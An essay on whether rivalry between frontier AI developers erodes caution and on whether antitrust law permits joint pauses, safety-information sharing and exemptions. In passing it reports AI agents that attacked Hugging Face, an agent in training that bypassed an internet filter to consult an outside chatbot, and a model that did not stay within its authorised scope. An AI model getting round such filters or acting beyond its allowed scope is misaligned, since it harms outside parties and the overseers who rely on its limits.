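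This is the most direct evidence that rivalry erodes caution, because Anthropic's rule now depends partly on the size of its lead. If a safety test gives an alarming result while the nearest rival is three weeks behind, the company is free to carry on. Epoch AI's index shows that short leads are normal.

But a company that weakens its promise doesn't necessarily act less safely. In November 2026 Amodei wrote in a post that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to him, quotes the post. A leading model typically stays in front for seven weeks, so a six-week delay could use up most of a company's lead. Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's reason for the delay, though, or tell when it would otherwise have been ready to start.

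OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in training bypassed an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

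So a company with close rivals will sometimes stop. But we can't tell from these cases what OpenAI would have done without rivals. It acted after its agents had attacked another company, and by mid-September a US senator was investigating the breach. The immediate cause of the September pause is also uncertain, since the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

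Shelving an unreliable model may also have been good business. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because customers will never buy a dangerous product. This incentive is strongest when the product harms the customer. A business will soon abandon an agent that deletes its files, but it may not notice or much care if the same developer's test agents break into a stranger's computers.

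An earlier failure to pause is just as hard to interpret. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says developers feared that others would carry on. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Developers that saw no use for a pause would have ignored the request even if they had trusted their rivals to pause too.

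Better evidence would come from comparing how long the same company tested similarly dangerous models when its rivals were close and when they were far behind. If it tested for 60 days with a long lead and 20 with a short one, rivalry would be a likely explanation. Anthropic's policy shows that the company considers its lead when deciding what to promise, but one policy can't show how much competition has reduced testing across the industry.

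### When rivals copy a safeguard

Competition can also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top". He says that when new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and that after a few did, those companies became much more interested in it.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to its offices and systems, similar to its employees' access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI within a day, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The timing is good evidence that Anthropic's promise influenced OpenAI's, although Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For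 AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI had already been discussing how to pace AI development for weeks.

In December, the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both companies had let evaluators in but were not giving them the full access promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who sees how one company trains its models could be very useful to a competitor. Competition can therefore lead a company to invite inspectors but limit what it shows them.

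Rivals can also copy a safeguard more easily if it doesn't delay their next model. A company can pay outside evaluators while it continues training. But if Anthropic paused for six months, OpenAI would fall behind other developers by pausing too, and might gain customers by refusing.

### The proposal to slow down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two developers can each pause for six months or keep going, and each scores the outcome from 0 to 10:

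| | Rival pauses | Rival keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | Company 8, rival 8 | Company 2, rival 10 |
| Company keeps going | Company 10, rival 2 | Company 5, rival 5 |

Each company scores higher by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and score 5, although both would have scored 8 by pausing. Suppose they agree to pause, and an outside evaluator has a 70 per cent chance of catching cheating early enough for the other company to resume work. A company that cheated would score 5 if caught and 10 otherwise, an average of 6.5, which is less than the 8 it would score by pausing. With these scores, pausing is better than cheating if the chance of being caught is above 40 per cent. Even imperfect inspection is therefore valuable, but only for companies that would prefer a joint pause to a race.

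In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatories and noted that they wanted to prepare for a future slowdown, not begin one. OpenAI said it supported the idea and that the world might at some point need to pace the technology.

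In September, Amodei went further, arguing that AI was now speeding up its own development and that a more capable group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he didn't explain how he arrived at this forecast. But his case for slowing down doesn't depend on the exact timing. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would let researchers use today's models to find out what goes wrong in training and how to prevent it.

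Amodei's plan begins with the outside evaluators. Frontier developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, says the limits might apply to the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei says he doesn't want to halt training altogether. Elon Musk endorsed the plan but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would do little about the dangers Amodei describes inside the companies, where the Hugging Face attack began.

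On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. None of these measures sets a common limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so they don't solve the problem in the table.

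### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. If two drug companies share a laboratory, for example, a court would ask whether they produce better medicines together and whether customers still have a choice.

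Courts condemn some agreements without weighing their benefits against their harms. These agreements, which lawyers call illegal per se, include those to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, they can't defend themselves by proving that people eat too much bread. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, fears that a court would treat a joint pause by AI developers the same way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

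Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might refuse to count safety among them. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) because Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition was beneficial. Felstead thinks AI might be different enough for a court to accept a safety defence, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies.

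David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run, and that the law protects restrictions that are part of a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have made their position worse by talking about slowing down. If they had announced that they were writing safety procedures together, he argues, any delay would have looked like a side effect.

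A company that wrongly judged an agreement with rivals to be lawful could have to pay customers three times their losses in an antitrust case. State attorneys general can also sue, and a friendly administration in Washington can't stop them. Informal encouragement from officials doesn't make an agreement lawful either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies that had propped up petrol prices weren't immune just because some officials knew about the scheme. A White House meeting about pacing AI development would therefore offer little protection unless Congress had authorised the resulting agreement.

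The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the Justice Department and FTC guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, as aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* recounts. The guidelines had included "safety zones" for deals the agencies were unlikely to challenge. The two agencies asked the public about replacements in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but had issued nothing by July. In October, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* noted that the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. A company can ask the department whether it would object to a specific plan.

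The old guidelines would not have protected a joint pause, because their safety zones excluded agreements that are illegal per se. New guidelines could help by explaining when officials would weigh a pause's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright. They would not bind the courts, though, or stop a customer from suing.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives firmer but narrower protection. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures. If the partners notify the government soon after they sign, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, rather than three times that amount. The law covers exchanges of research information but generally not promises to limit research outside the venture, and an agreement to pause training would be such a promise.

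European law gives companies more room to argue that they may coordinate. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. It must also include only indispensable restrictions and must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. In principle, even a limit on output could qualify, but the companies would have to prove that it met every condition.

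The EU fined several carmakers about $1 billion for jointly holding back technology, according to Clubic. They had collaborated on equipment to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to do better than the law required. That agreement made cars dirtier, whereas a pause in AI development would be meant to make AI safer. The case still shows why officials might want proof that companies were using a pause to improve their safeguards and not just to save money.

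### Two agreements between the same companies

Suppose three developers agree that whenever one finds a way for a model to escape its test environment, it will tell the others within two days. They describe the flaw and the repair, but do not share their prices, customers or release dates. If each has an independent 40 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, sharing raises the chance that all three know about it from 6 per cent to 78 per cent.

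Now suppose the same companies agree not to train a model larger than today's largest before 1 January 2028. Their motive may be the same, but this time they promise each other not to offer customers a better product.

| | Sharing security test results | Fixing a date for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| What customers might lose | Little, if the companies keep their commercial plans secret | Better models that one company would have sold sooner |
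| Sherman Act, section 1 | A court would probably weigh the agreement and allow it | A court might condemn it without considering safety |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Could apply to a properly organised venture | Probably wouldn't apply |
| Article 101(3) | Easy to satisfy, if the companies need an exemption at all | Possible, but hard to prove |

In 2014 the FTC and Justice Department said that properly designed systems for sharing technical details of cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq considers this a useful model for AI, but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their output, pace of development or release dates. Sharing could also become unlawful if the three developers used their security meetings to discuss what each would launch and when.

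Fixing a date might still be good for society. Suppose the delay would cost customers $100 billion but cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected saving would be $200 billion, twice the cost. But an American court that considered the agreement illegal per se would not weigh these costs and benefits. European officials could weigh them, but would want evidence for the two probabilities.

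Many possible agreements lie between these two. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that others then stop developing similar ones. They describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
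| Collective | The developers, by prior agreement | High |
| Shared auditor | An auditor with whom each developer has a separate contract | Lower than for a collective agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Legal duty | Congress, through rules that every frontier developer must obey | Largely disappears |

The features that make a pause work also help a plaintiff prove that it is an agreement. In the game above, the companies pause only if they expect cheating to have consequences. A written promise, regular inspections and a rule for resuming work would reassure them, but an antitrust plaintiff could cite all three as evidence.

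### What the companies asked for

The companies' requests differ, and so do descriptions of them. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In a footnote to his September essay, he also wrote that some coordination would need government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. A waiver that covered only conversations might let Anthropic and OpenAI discuss which experiments were too dangerous, but leave them open to a lawsuit if they then agreed on a date to slow down.

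Lawyers have described the request more broadly. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says Amodei wanted permission for rivals to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" to coordinate a slowdown. If so, some of them were privately seeking more than Amodei had publicly requested.

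OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, however, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. The talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Lehane and Amodei may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind, so both could be right.

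Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal's sponsors had added it to the annual defence bill. The exemption would help with the agreement to share test results but not with the agreement to fix a date.

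### Who would gain from an exemption

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) argue that the request for an antitrust exemption is not really about safety. They call it "a ruse" and propose their own way to structure safety talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers that would protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

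Regulation can favour large companies. If annual audits cost $50 million, they would take 0.1 per cent of a developer's revenue if that revenue were $50 billion, but half if it were $100 million. Il Foglio points out that Anthropic has accepted outside evaluators and wants governments to impose them on its competitors, which economists call raising rivals' costs. It also cites economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which illegal sellers and moral campaigners both support a ban on alcohol. A rule that makes Anthropic richer can therefore still be justified.

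A freeze could help whoever is ahead when it begins. A six-month freeze could make a typical lead almost four times as long. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and doubts that its chief executive should set the pace. However, a private freeze would protect the leaders only if their challengers joined. If Meta or Moonshot kept training, either could use those six months to overtake the leaders.

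Critics also doubt that the inspectors would be independent. David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, says that METR, the evaluation group Amodei suggested, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm that earns $200 million a year from a company has a reason to avoid upsetting it. A regulator could weaken that incentive by choosing the evaluators itself and charging the companies a fee.

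Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, would rather use existing laws. In her op-ed *Slippery slop*, she argues that courts can already hold AI companies liable for negligence and defective products, and that prosecutors should pursue executives over the Hugging Face attack. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. Unlike a private agreement, liability applies to a careless company that refuses to cooperate. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

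Supporters of a safe harbour, a legal protection for specified conduct, worry more about what cautious lawyers will tell companies now than about whether the companies would eventually win in court. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even cooperation that clearly benefits the public. He thinks officials are right to distrust agreements between competitors, and he favours a narrow mechanism over a general exemption, with conditions that stop companies from using safety as a cover for collusion. In Lawfare, he also suggested that antitrust agencies promise to assess good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

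The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, suggested a safe harbour for research collaborations whose members hold up to 25 per cent of the market. That might help small developers but wouldn't cover a pact between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which probably hold far more. A safe harbour for those three could cover only named dangers, require a government official at every meeting and publication of the results, and expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. It should also let smaller developers receive the warnings the three share, since otherwise only the leaders' products would become safer.

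The two camps disagree less about whether rivals may share safety information than about whether they may agree to slow down. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, says that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Neither has said that companies may agree to train more slowly. If Congress thinks they should slow down, it would do better to order it than to let companies negotiate the terms, because an order would also bind those that refused to join an agreement.

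### Project Glasswing as shield and gate

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how a safety measure can affect competition without slowing development. Its members got early access to Claude Mythos Preview to repair flaws in important software.

Some of the benefits reach outsiders. If a member uses the model to repair a flaw in a widely used operating system, every hospital running that system becomes safer. But if a bank repairs its own private software, a competing bank doesn't benefit. The advantage is greatest for a company that sells security. Suppose two such companies compete for a hospital's business, and only one can use Mythos Preview. If that company finds 50 serious flaws during a trial and its competitor finds 10, the hospital will probably choose it, even if the competitor's staff are just as good.

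Glasswing's members also share technical information and best practices. According to aicentral, an analysis in ProMarket argued that the arrangement might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, and that AI companies have often exaggerated security risks to justify restricting their models. Whether the arrangement is legal depends partly on who chooses the members. A company may usually decide by itself whom to sell to, but if existing members agreed to keep a competitor out, that could be a group boycott, which courts sometimes condemn outright.

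The defensive argument also weakens with time. Once other developers catch up, continued exclusion mainly protects the members' business. The gap may have been short in this case. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to the newer Mythos 5 that June, so the public had already been able to use it.

Governments now also help control who gets early access. In the same month, Trump asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners", and his administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Government involvement makes it harder for a developer to favour its own investors, but it can also let officials favour their own backers. Anthropic or the government could reduce both risks by reserving some early-access places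 for small security companies and schools and setting a date for wider release.

### The FTC inquiry and the bills in Congress

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The inquiry covers the whole industry and concerns AI safety, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). It began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so Amodei's later request for a waiver can't have prompted it. The inquiry is therefore not evidence that officials suspect the companies of forming a cartel.

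The FTC also enforces laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. A developer that falsely told customers it tested models in a sealed environment could be guilty of deception, regardless of how many competitors it had. But the FTC can bring antitrust cases too, and companies under investigation may worry more about what their records of safety talks contain.

Binding rules would remove much of the need for private agreements. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. A related provision would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In September the act's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill might be ready for a vote in December, according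 to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

In his November essay, Amodei also concentrates on legislation. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, to set speed limits that prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and to pace frontier development more generally. He opposes weakening companies' liability or stopping states from passing stricter rules in most areas. Townhall had complained that his September essay ignored product liability. His position on liability answers that suspicion about his motives, but not the complaint that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

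Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Yet on 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was still unclear what form Congress's work on AI would take. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own committees' authority.
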